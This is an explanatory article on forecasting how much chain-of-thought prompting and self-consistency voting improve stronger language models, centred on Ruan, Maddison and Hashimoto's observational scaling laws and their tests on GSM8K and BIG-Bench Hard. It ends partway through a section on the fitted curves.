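# Predicting how much chain-of-thought and self-consistency will help stronger language models

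## The two techniques and the forecasting problem

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by continuing the text. The same model can score very differently on the same test depending on how people ask the questions. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets the model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer. Self-consistency (SC) generates several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer. Neither technique changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call both post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model's performance after its initial training. Other examples are web browsers, calculators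 and further training on specialised data.

How much either technique helps depends on the model. CoT slightly lowered the scores of some weak models and tripled those of some stronger ones. People who propose new prompting methods want to know the gain in advance, as do people who must judge what next year's model will be able to do once users have found the best way to prompt it. For a while, the published evidence suggested that this gain could not be predicted. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) then showed that results from weaker public models can largely predict it.

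### One problem, three ways of answering it

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of prompting a model with a few solved problems for it to imitate, followed by a new question. In direct answering, each solved problem consists of a question and its answer. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting adds the working. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model has to work out how many it has now. With direct answering, the model gave 27, which is wrong. With CoT, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9.

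In both cases the model decoded greedily, meaning that at each position it wrote the most probable next piece of text, so one prompt gives one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew the text at random from the model's probabilities instead, so that each run could take a different route. Suppose that five such runs on the apple problem end in 9, 3, 9, 29 and 9. (The run that ends in 3 forgot the purchase, and the one that ends in 29 forgot the lunch.) Three votes go to 9, and 9 is the answer. For *m* sampled answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the rule is

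$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator is 1 when a run ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The winner needs only more votes than any rival, which may be fewer than half. The idea is that sound routes tend to meet at the same answer while mistakes scatter. It needs answers that one can compare for equality, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and it multiplies the cost of answering by the number of runs.

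Both the content of the written steps and their position before the answer matter. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which solved 6.5% of a set of word problems by direct answering and 14.3% with CoT. When it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it solved 6.4%, so the gain doesn't come merely from producing more text, and so doing more computation, before answering. When it gave its reasoning only after the answer, it solved 6.1%. Position matters because once the model has written "3 apples left", that result is part of the input from which it computes the rest. A model whose steps are mostly wrong will compute its answers from wrong results, which is one reason to expect the gain to depend on how good the model already is.

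### Tests, models and compute

Those word problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,000 of them are kept for testing. BIG-Bench Hard is a broader test with 23 tasks, such as working out dates or evaluating logical expressions, taken from a collection of more than 200. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the benchmark's creators removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater.

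GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard are no longer hard for the top models. In spring 2026 the leaderboard site CodeSOTA listed eleven models at 98% or higher on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of its problems contain serious errors, so there may be nothing left to gain. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported scores above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and introduced a harder replacement. This is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point where the top models score close to a benchmark's ceiling and too close together to tell apart, and reports signs of it in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. Although nobody needs a forecast of the next GSM8K score, the benchmark is still a good test of forecasting methods because results exist for both very weak and very strong models. One can hide the strong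 models' results, forecast them from the weak models' results, and compare the forecasts with the actual scores.

The kind of model matters as much as the test. A base model has had only its initial training, in predicting text, and tends to continue a question in whatever way resembles its training data, which is why solved examples in the prompt are so useful. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on requests and good responses to them, and usually does as asked without examples. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct outputs), in a way that leads it to write long chains of thought unprompted. This makes it awkward to compare a reasoning model "with CoT" and "without", since it already uses the technique by default. Ruan and colleagues fitted their forecasts for the two techniques on base models, which avoids this problem.

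As for size, people often quote the number of parameters, but training compute is usually the better measure. It counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training, and a standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. Llama-2 7B, a public model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Even compute is an imperfect guide, since two developers can spend the same amount and end up with models of quite different ability.

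### The threshold at 100 billion parameters

The forecasting problem began with results from Wei and colleagues, who ran both kinds of prompt on several model families at several sizes. The table below shows their results on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | CoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
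| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" found that CoT doesn't help small models and improves performance only at around 100 billion parameters. Small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and often never reached an answer that a program could extract. Of the 45 errors the paper examined from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, it attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a missing step. When asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, that model multiplied 4 by 6, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted the feet to 48 inches and divided.

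The claim that mattered most, made in an appendix to the CoT paper, is that CoT's success "cannot be predicted only by extrapolating the performance of small scale models", because CoT hurts the performance of most models under 10 billion parameters. A companion survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), extended this idea to other techniques, calling a technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until someone applies it to a large enough model. The survey puts the threshold for both CoT on word problems and SC at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. If techniques behave this way, a researcher with only small models could discard a method that would have worked very well on large ones.

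CoT can help models with well under 100 billion parameters. In the table, PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 4.2% to 15.8% with CoT. The emergence survey also includes a case in which LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their working for 8-digit additions began to benefit at 40 million parameters. The survey warns that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data could lower it.

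Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 small models. The Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters solved 46.8% of GSM8K, about the same as GPT-3 with CoT at 175 billion. At 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scored 91.8% and a Mistral model 54.8%. The Qwen2.5 family was trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the half-billion model saw all of them, its training took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP against GPT-3's 3 × 10²³, so GPT-3 had 350 times as many parameters but used only about six times as much compute. These scores don't measure how much the written steps contributed, but they do show that multi-step reasoning doesn't need 100 billion parameters.

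Studies that looked directly for a threshold have found that it is much lower and varies by task. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) reports CoT tests on 23 open models. The threshold fell between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters for one form of logical inference, and between 1.5 and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a primitive but useful form of step-by-step reasoning in models with about a million parameters, after training designed for the purpose. Parameter count was the wrong measure to use because it tracked ability reasonably well only while developers trained their models in similar ways, as they did in 2022.

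### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

Part of the apparent jump also comes from measuring in percentage points. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a score that improves steadily with scale has to flatten out at both ends. The usual description of such a path is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here *p* is the share of right answers and *x* is the log-odds, the natural log of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A model that gets 90% right has odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. At 50% the log-odds are 0, and at 10% they are −2.2. Adding 2.2 to the log-odds therefore raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, but from 90% to only 98.8%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. If they rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and near the bottom of that curve a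 rise in log-odds barely changes accuracy.

PaLM's results are a good test. Its direct-answering scores of 4.9%, 9.6% and 17.9% become log-odds of −2.97, −2.24 and −1.52. Each eight- or ninefold increase in size added 0.72, so the three points lie almost on a straight line. A line through the two smaller models' log-odds would have forecast 18.6% for the largest, which actually scored 17.9%.

The same exercise fails with CoT. The scores of 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% have log-odds of −3.15, −0.85 and 0.28. Extending a line through the first two points gives a forecast of 83% for the largest model, which is 26 points too high, and the forecast gain is 64 points instead of 39. Someone who had only the 8-billion-parameter model would have seen CoT slightly lower the score and might well have stopped there.

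Measured in log-odds, however, the gain from CoT rises from −0.2 at 8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 62 billion and 1.8 at 540 billion, so most of the change happens before 100 billion. Three sizes are too few to show the shape of the curve between them. Ruan and colleagues make this point about the debate on emergence in general, noting that with about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth curve that rises quickly looks just like a jump. A single family rarely has more than five sizes, so getting more points means pooling families. That requires a measure of ability that works across all of them, which neither parameters nor compute provides.

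### The question

Given results for weaker models with and without a technique, what will the technique add to a stronger model that does not exist yet?

Write *p*₀ for the score under direct answering, *p*₁ for the score with the technique, and *s* for some measure of how capable a model is. The forecaster knows both scores for models up to some level of *s* and wants

$$G(s^*) = p_1(s^*) - p_0(s^*)$$

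at a level *s*\* beyond all of them. For voting, the natural baseline is a single chain of thought, because SC is something one adds to CoT. Two curves have to hold up outside the range that produced them, and an error in either goes straight into the gain. In the PaLM example the direct-answering curve was nearly perfect and the gain was still off by 25 points. Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed a wide range of post-training enhancements in 2023, left the matter open: they noted that many work only in large enough models, and that it was unclear how the benefit changes as training compute grows.

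Any such forecast also assumes that future models will resemble today's in the ways relevant to the forecast. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. Its automated judges estimated a new model's ability by comparing its written solutions with those of earlier models. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models released a few months later.

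## Forecasting scores with and without a technique from weaker models

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It gets 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Qwen1.5-4B took about a seventh of that compute and gets 57%, so no smooth curve of MMLU score against training compute will pass near both models. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by using each model's scores on standard benchmarks, rather than its training compute, to forecast how it would do on GSM8K with and without CoT.

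### From eight benchmarks to three numbers

The method starts from a table of scores for 77 base models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (writing short programs), ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), XWinograd (the same task in several languages) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions). Most of the scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and the researchers ran most of the missing evaluations themselves. Less than 1% of the table was still empty, and they filled those cells with estimates based on the other scores.

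A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so much of the information in the eight columns is redundant. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them by finding the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%. A model's capability scores are its values on these three components.

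The first component, which the paper calls general capability, has positive weights on all eight benchmarks, from 0.55 for GSM8K down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA. The second, labelled reasoning, has positive weights on maths and code and a large negative weight on HellaSwag. HumanEval dominates the third, labelled programming. These labels are convenient but shouldn't be relied on. The analysis didn't rescale the benchmark scores, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more.

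Three assumptions connect these scores to compute and to the task one wants to forecast:

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m .$$

*m* is a model and *f* its family. *E* is its error rate on the target task, *S* its capability scores, *C* its training compute and *B* its error rate on benchmark *i*. The function σ is the logistic curve, so σ⁻¹ turns a rate into log-odds. On the left, the log-odds on the target task are a weighted sum of the capability scores. In the middle, capability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family. On the right, benchmark results are weighted sums of the capability scores, so one can infer *S* from published results.

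Only the middle equation has a family subscript on its coefficients, because model families may differ in how much ability they get from their compute. The whole method depends on the assumption that two models with the same capability scores do equally well on the target task, even if they come from different families.

The middle equation fits the first component well. In each of the twelve families the paper plots, a straight line explained at least 94% of the variation. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. These lines are fitted to few points, only three for Llama-2, and three points often lie close to some line. The fit is less consistent for the second component, where a line explained 47% of the variation in the original Llama family and 28% in StarCoder, a family of code models.

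### One curve for each way of prompting

To forecast a score, Ruan and colleagues fitted

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

by least squares. The extra factor *h*, which they kept between 0.8 and 1, allows for tasks on which even a hopeless model gets some answers right by guessing. In the GSM8K forecasts *h* came out as 1, so the log-odds of a right answer are simply a weighted sum of the capability scores plus a constant.

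They fitted this formula separately for each prompting method. Direct answering and CoT with eight worked examples both used greedy decoding. For SC, each model generated five chains of thought per question at temperature 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). The baseline for SC was a single chain sampled the same way.

GSM8K was both the target and one of the eight benchmarks, which would have made the forecast trivial, so the researchers dropped it from the predictors and recomputed the components from the other seven. The forecast of a model's CoT score on word problems uses its results on general knowledge, science, common sense, truthfulness and code, but no maths test.

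A weighted sum of principal components is hard to picture, so the paper converts it into compute. Within one family, the weighted sum should rise linearly with log compute:

$$\beta^\top S_m + \alpha = w_f \log C_m + b_f .$$

One fits *w* and *b* on the Llama-2 models and then solves for the compute at which a Llama-2 model would have the same weighted sum as model *m*:

$$\log \bar C_m = \frac{\beta^\top S_m + \alpha - b}{w} .$$

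This is the Llama-2-equivalent compute. If *x* is the base-10 logarithm of this compute, measured in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the log-odds on GSM8K are 1.09*x* − 4.77 with direct answering and 2.04*x* − 5.53 with CoT. The conversion relabels the axis and doesn't change any forecast.

On a chart with both curves, one model can sit at two different places on the axis, because the weights β used to convert its benchmark scores to Llama-2-equivalent compute differ between the curves. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Putting its benchmark scores into the paper's formulas gives a Llama-2-equivalent compute of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for direct answering and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ for CoT. The vertical gap between the curves at a given point is therefore the forecast gain only for a Llama-2 model with that much compute. For any other model, the forecast gain is the difference between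 the two scores, each worked out separately.

The forecasts also need the new model's benchmark scores as input, so a compute budget alone isn't enough to predict a CoT score. This seems to have confused enough readers that a July 2024 revision of the paper added clarifications about it. For a model that doesn't exist yet, one first has to guess its benchmark scores, perhaps by extrapolating the trend in its model family, and any error in that guess adds to the errors described below.

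### The test on 30 larger training runs

The researchers split the 77 models by training compute. They fit the curves on the 47 models at or below 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of Llama-2 7B, and tested them on the other 30. They also used only the 47 to compute the principal components and fill the gaps in the table, so that no information about the test models leaked into the fit. As baselines, they made two simpler forecasts with the same S-shaped curve, replacing the capability scores with training compute in one and the number of parameters in the other.

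The paper reports mean squared errors. The table shows their square roots, which one can read as typical errors in accuracy points.

| Test and prompt | Number of parameters | Training compute | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answering | 11 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, CoT | 44 | 19 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, CoT with SC | 47 | 19 | 7.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answering | 19 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
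| BIG-Bench Hard, CoT | 33 | 5.7 | 9.8 |

On GSM8K, the capability scores gave much more accurate predictions than the alternatives. An error of 7 points on CoT scores is small, given that the test models scored up to around 80%. The 2.7-point error for direct answering is a little less impressive than it looks, because even the best models scored only around 40% that way.

Parameter count predicted performance with CoT so badly because the two were almost unrelated in the training group. OPT-66B has about 25 times as many parameters as Phi-2 but scores 27% on MMLU, compared with Phi-2's 58%. With models like these in the group, the best-fitting curve was nearly flat and gave a forecast of roughly 10% for models of every size, so a parameter threshold would not have helped a forecaster in 2024.

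Neither baseline is strong, since both pool families that got very different results from the same resources. A compute curve within one family would be a fairer comparison. The appendix reports such curves on other tasks for Qwen1.5 and OPT, which have more sizes than most families. Each family's curve extrapolated accurately on one task and failed on another. The compute baseline also covers two fewer test models, because Mistral AI hasn't published the training compute of Mistral 7B or Mixtral, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points.

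The test may have been easier than the paper's description of forecasting strong models from weak ones suggests, because the models were split by compute, which is a poor guide to strength. Phi-2 was in the training group, but the paper's table shows that 11 of the 30 test models scored lower than Phi-2 on MMLU, including BLOOM, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and every CodeLlama model except the largest. For these models, the forecast may have been closer to interpolation than extrapolation.

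In another respect, the test was harder than it sounds. Of the 47 training models, 29 belong to five older families (Pythia, OPT, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J and XGLM) and scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, about what guessing gives. These help locate the bottom of the curve, but the other 18 mostly determine the steep part, which decides the forecast for strong models. The curves also had to work for six families that appear only in the test group. Three of them (Llama-3, CodeLlama and the original Qwen) came from developers with other models in the training group, while Yi, Mistral and Mixtral came from developers with none.

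### BIG-Bench Hard and other tasks

The second test of CoT used BIG-Bench Hard. Ruan and colleagues adjusted each task's accuracy for guessing, averaged the results across tasks, and repeated the procedure with the same cutoff and number of components.

This time the result was mixed. Capability scores gave the better forecast for direct answering, but with CoT, training compute had a typical error of 5.7 points, compared with 9.8 for capability scores. The paper calls the success of training compute surprising and suggests that averaging over many tasks may smooth out the differences between families. It also notes that the compute curve is far off for the Phi models. Both points are reasonable. But the paper forecasts CoT scores on only two benchmarks, and training compute did better on one of them, so the evidence that capability scores are better for this purpose comes mainly from GSM8K.

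Tasks that involve no technique provide more support. The 2022 survey of emergent abilities had listed four of these tasks as emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Forecasts from capability scores were more accurate than forecasts from compute on all four, and on three harder benchmarks from a newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the typical error was 4.7 points for forecasts from capability scores and 11 for forecasts from compute.

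The forecast failed on one task, transliterating English into the phonetic alphabet. The curve fitted the training models to within about 2 points but missed the test models by about 31. The paper's explanation is that none of the eight benchmarks covers this skill well. That seems right, and this problem limits the method in general. Capability scores reflect only what their benchmarks measure, and a good fit on weak models doesn't show that the benchmarks cover every skill a task needs. CoT on word problems depends on knowledge, reading and orderly multi-step work, which MMLU and HumanEval probably cover. But forecasts could fail in the same way for a technique that relies on an ability outside the eight benchmarks.

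### Moving the cutoff and changing the number of components

Because a predictor can do well at a single cutoff by chance, the researchers varied the cutoff so that the test group ranged from 60% of the models down to 5%, and measured the area under each predictor's error curve. The area for the three-component predictor was about a seventh of the area for training compute with CoT, about a fifth with SC, and about a thirtieth with direct answering, so its advantage on GSM8K doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

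For the emergent tasks, the paper also splits the models by task score instead of by compute. This is closer to forecasting strong models from weak ones, since it keeps models like Phi-2 out of the training group if they already do well. The paper doesn't report this split for CoT or SC, though it would be the most useful addition to the GSM8K results.

The number of components matters more. The typical error of the CoT forecast was 14 points with one component, 8.9 with two, 6.9 with three and 17 with four. The error on the training models kept falling, from 9.6 points with one component to 4.0 with four. The fourth component led to overfitting because it helped the curve match quirks of the 47 training models that the 30 test models didn't share.

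The paper uses three components throughout, partly because they cover 97% of the variation and partly because three gave the best results in most of the experiments. If results on the test models influenced that choice, the 6.9 points are somewhat flattering, since a forecaster without those results might have picked two or four. Using two would have made the forecasts only slightly worse, but using four would have made them nearly as bad as forecasts based on training compute.

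Running every new prompting method on 47 models is expensive, so the paper also looks for a smaller set that would do. From all possible combinations of whole families within a given budget, it picks the set *M* that minimises

$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(S^\top S\,(S_M^\top S_M)^{-1}\right),$$

where *S* holds the capability scores of all the models and *S_M* those of the chosen ones. In linear regression, this quantity is proportional to the expected prediction error. It is small when the chosen models are spread widely across all three components, so that no direction rests on one or two models.

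With 12 well-chosen models, the typical error was 3.1 points for direct answering and 11 for CoT. One random draw of 12 did worse, with errors of 3.6 and 23. The paper concludes that 12 models maintain the overall accuracy of the full set. That is about right for direct answering, but for CoT the error was more than 50% larger than with all 47 models. Someone testing a new technique would get the general shape of the curve from 12 models, but the forecast for any particular strong model would be noticeably worse.

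### Predictions registered in May 2024

Because choices like the number of components can drift towards whatever works on the test set, the best check is on models that didn't exist when the researchers made them. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas with the first version of the paper in May 2024 and promised to come back to them after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, which were among the strongest open models at the time. (The July revision also corrected a minor error that shifted some results slightly, so the formulas they checked may differ a little from the original ones.)

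In the figure that adds the new models, the typical error is 5.1 points for direct answering, 7.7 for CoT and 8.0 for SC. When training compute is used to make the forecasts instead, the errors are 9.4, 21 and 21 points. The figure gives one test error per curve, apparently for the old and new test models together. If so, the errors on the 20 new models alone were about 7 points for direct answering and 9 for CoT and SC.

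CoT forecasts were thus only slightly less accurate for models that had not yet been released. This is the strongest piece of evidence in the paper, because tuning done in May could not have fitted the forecasts to Llama 3.1. But the new models came out within four months of the forecast, and most came from developers whose earlier models were already in the table. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be if companies changed how they train models.

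The direct-answering forecast, "a bit off" in the paper's words, did worse. Its error roughly doubled, on scores that are low to begin with. This error matters because direct answering is the baseline, even though people avoid it for word problems when they can. Forecasting the baseline 5 points too low adds 5 points to the forecast gain.

One possible cause is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training text. The paper lists this among its limitations. A model that has memorised some final answers could do better at direct answering than its general ability would suggest, and the method cannot detect this. The paper also notes that it assumes each model family turns compute into ability at one steady rate, an assumption developers can easily break by changing the training data between model sizes.

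### Why the fitted weights aren't a recipe

Since capability scores are weighted sums of benchmark scores, one can rewrite each curve as a weighted sum of the benchmarks. In the appendix of Ruan and colleagues, the weight on MMLU in the GSM8K formula rises from 1.53 with direct answering to 5.03 with CoT, and the weight on HumanEval rises from 1.92 to 2.58. Taken at face value, these weights imply that a model 10 points better on MMLU and otherwise identical has GSM8K log-odds 0.15 higher with direct answering and 0.50 higher with CoT.

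The paper treats this as guidance for building models. It argues that scaling in a way that improves general knowledge and code leads to larger gains from CoT, while improving the kind of common sense that Winogrande tests doesn't necessarily help. This would be very useful to know and may be partly true, but the weights are weak evidence for it, as comparing the different sets in the paper shows. The conference version has a figure with another set for GSM8K, presumably from a slightly different fit, and the appendix has a set for BIG-Bench Hard.

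| Weight, from direct answering to CoT | GSM8K, appendix | GSM8K, figure | BIG-Bench Hard, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.53 → 5.03 | 2.13 → 2.90 | 1.41 → 0.84 |
| HumanEval | 1.92 → 2.58 | 2.34 → 3.68 | 3.63 → 5.62 |
| XWinograd | 0.13 → −2.39 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 1.96 |

In the GSM8K formula from the appendix, MMLU's weight grows the most. In the figure, HumanEval's weight grows the most, and MMLU's grows by only about a third. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU's weight falls with CoT. Someone using these weights as advice would therefore put extra effort into general knowledge based on the first column but not the third.

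This happens because the benchmarks are closely correlated. If models that do well on MMLU nearly always do well on HumanEval too, a formula that gives a large weight to MMLU forecasts almost the same scores as one that gives a large weight to HumanEval, and small changes in the data determine which fits best. Using three components adds to the problem because only three numbers and a constant are fitted. The seven benchmark weights all follow from those, so no benchmark's weight can change on its own.

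XWinograd is the clearest case. Its weight of −2.39 means the CoT formula predicts better results on word problems for models that are *worse* at resolving pronouns across languages. This may come from differences like those between two of the training models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 7B. They score about the same on MMLU (44%) and ARC-C (53%), but Phi-1.5 does far better on HumanEval (34% against 13%) and far worse on XWinograd (51% against 75%). In the formula, the HumanEval difference adds 0.55 to Phi-1.5's log-odds, and the XWinograd difference adds another 0.58. Weak multilingual skills are unlikely to help with arithmetic, so low XWinograd scores are probably a marker for something else about the Phi models, such as the synthetic text that Microsoft trained them on.

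A marker works for forecasting as long as future models show the same pattern, but developers can't use it to improve reasoning, since making a model worse at foreign languages won't help. The same doubt applies to the weights that sound sensible. Developers who trained on a lot of code may also have filtered their data better or added more worked solutions, and a table of finished models can't separate these effects. Testing whether code training increases the gain from CoT would require training otherwise identical models with different amounts of code.

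HumanEval is the only benchmark in the table whose weight increases in all three columns. If any of these associations is causal, the most likely is the one between programming and CoT.

### Phi and the code models

The conversion to compute works for any family, so the paper replots the CoT curve against each family's own compute. Most families' curves look similar. The exceptions are Phi and DeepSeek-Coder, which was trained mainly on code. According to the paper, both benefit from CoT earlier than other families but improve more slowly as they grow.

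According to the fitted formulas, Llama-2 models reach 10% on GSM8K with CoT at about 4 × 10²² FLOP and 50% at about 5 × 10²³. DeepSeek-Coder models reach 10% at about 2 × 10²², half as much, but wouldn't reach 50% until about 2 × 10²⁴, several times the compute of the largest model in the family. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2.04 to the log-odds for Llama-2, 1.06 for DeepSeek-Coder and 1.00 for Phi. Phi starts improving at such low compute that it reaches 50% with less than a hundredth of what Llama-2 needs.

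These comparisons are tentative. The Phi family has only two models here, so a line fits them exactly and its slope of 1.00 has no independent check. DeepSeek-Coder has only three. Phi's early start is also partly due to how compute is counted because, as the paper acknowledges, the count leaves out the compute that other models used to write Phi's synthetic training text. The family curves show scores with CoT without subtracting direct-answering scores, so they show which families do well with CoT at a given amount of compute, not how much CoT adds.

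Someone who tried CoT only on small Phi models would have expected it to work early and improve gradually, while someone using small Llama-2 models would have seen almost no benefit and then a steep climb. Neither would have predicted the other family's curve from compute alone. Pooling families by capability score is meant to solve this problem, and on GSM8K it largely did.

### The error in the gain itself

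All the errors so far are errors in predicted scores. The paper says it can reliably predict the gains from CoT and SC, and it plots the curves whose difference is the gain. But it evaluates each curve separately and never compares the forecast gain with the actual gain for each test model.

Suppose the forecast misses a model's direct-answering score by *e*₀ and its CoT score by *e*₁. The error in the gain is then *e*₁ − *e*₀, and its mean square over the test models is

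$$\overline{(e_1-e_0)^2} = \overline{e_1^2} + \overline{e_0^2} - 2\,\overline{e_0 e_1} .$$

The paper reports the first two terms on the right. The last term depends on whether the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, which can't be determined from the reported errors, but the first two terms limit its size. With typical errors of 6.9 and 2.7 points on GSM8K, the typical error in the gain must be between 4 and 10 points, and it is about 7 if the two errors are unrelated. On BIG-Bench Hard, the range is 4 to 15 points. With the newer models included, the range on GSM8K is 3 to 13 points.

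There are reasons to expect either end of these ranges. If a model is better at arithmetic than its other benchmark scores suggest, both forecasts will be too low and the errors will partly cancel in the gain. If it has memorised answers or learned from many worked solutions, only one of its two scores may be unexpectedly high, and then the gain will be off by the full error in that forecast. The researchers released their data, so anyone could find out which end is right by subtracting one column from another.

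For CoT on GSM8K, a forecast is useful even at the upper limit of its typical error. CoT added more than 30 points for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, and a forecaster who is typically off by 7 points, or even 10, can tell a gain of that size from no gain. Extending a line through the two smaller PaLM models missed by 25 points.

The gain from SC is much smaller than the gain from CoT. The fitted curves never put it above 12 points with five samples. The reported errors cover greedy CoT and SC but not the single sampled chain that serves as SC's baseline. If the single chain was about as hard to forecast as greedy CoT, the error in the forecast gain could be anywhere from about 1 point, which would be excellent, to 14, which would make the forecast worthless. The errors very likely mostly cancel, because the same models wrote chains of thought for the same questions in both cases, and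 the fitted weights for greedy CoT and SC are close (5.03 and 5.58 on MMLU, 2.58 and 2.45 on HumanEval). This is a good argument, but the reported errors can't confirm it, and the paper's claim about SC depends on it much more than its claim about CoT does.

### From one technique to everything developers do

The 2024 paper studies only simple prompting methods, and lists further training and heavier use of compute at answering time as cases its approach doesn't yet cover. Since then, developers have combined so many techniques that it is often hard to tell what a model would score without any one of them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore ask the broader question of what score a model can reach with a given budget for initial training and current post-training practice, and how stable the answer is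 as the field changes.

They use about 5,000 existing evaluation results and 2,000 new ones. With quantile regression, they fit an S-shaped curve near the upper edge of the data, so that most models with a given amount of compute fall below it. The curve can never go down as compute rises. Their predictor is training compute, which did poorly in the GSM8K forecasts. That weakness matters less for an upper-edge curve than for one through the middle of the data, because a model like BLOOM, which scored low for its compute, lies far below the curve and hardly affects it.

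The upper edge is a better guide than an average curve for a single prompt to how capable next year's models could be once developers have done their best with them. Forecasts of it also start from a compute budget, which can be known before a model exists, so forecasters don't have to guess benchmark scores first. But the upper edge doesn't show how much a single technique helps, because it combines the effects of prompting, further training and everything else that good developers do, and there is no curve without the technique to subtract from it.

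## What the fitted curves say about the size of the gain

Ruan and colleagues published a formula for each way of prompting when they registered their predictions, and the size of the CoT gain these formulas imply depends heavily on the unit. For Llama-2 models on GSM8K, the gain in accuracy points rises and then falls as the models get stronger. The gain in log-odds grows at a steady rate, and the gain in equivalent training compute grows so fast that its larger values are hard to believe.

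### Four points on the GSM8K curves

With *x* as before (the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP), the log-odds of a right answer are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct answering:}&\quad 1.09x - 4.77\\
\text{CoT:}&\quad 2.04x - 5.53\\
\text{CoT with SC:}&\quad 2.19x - 5.74
\end{aligned}$$

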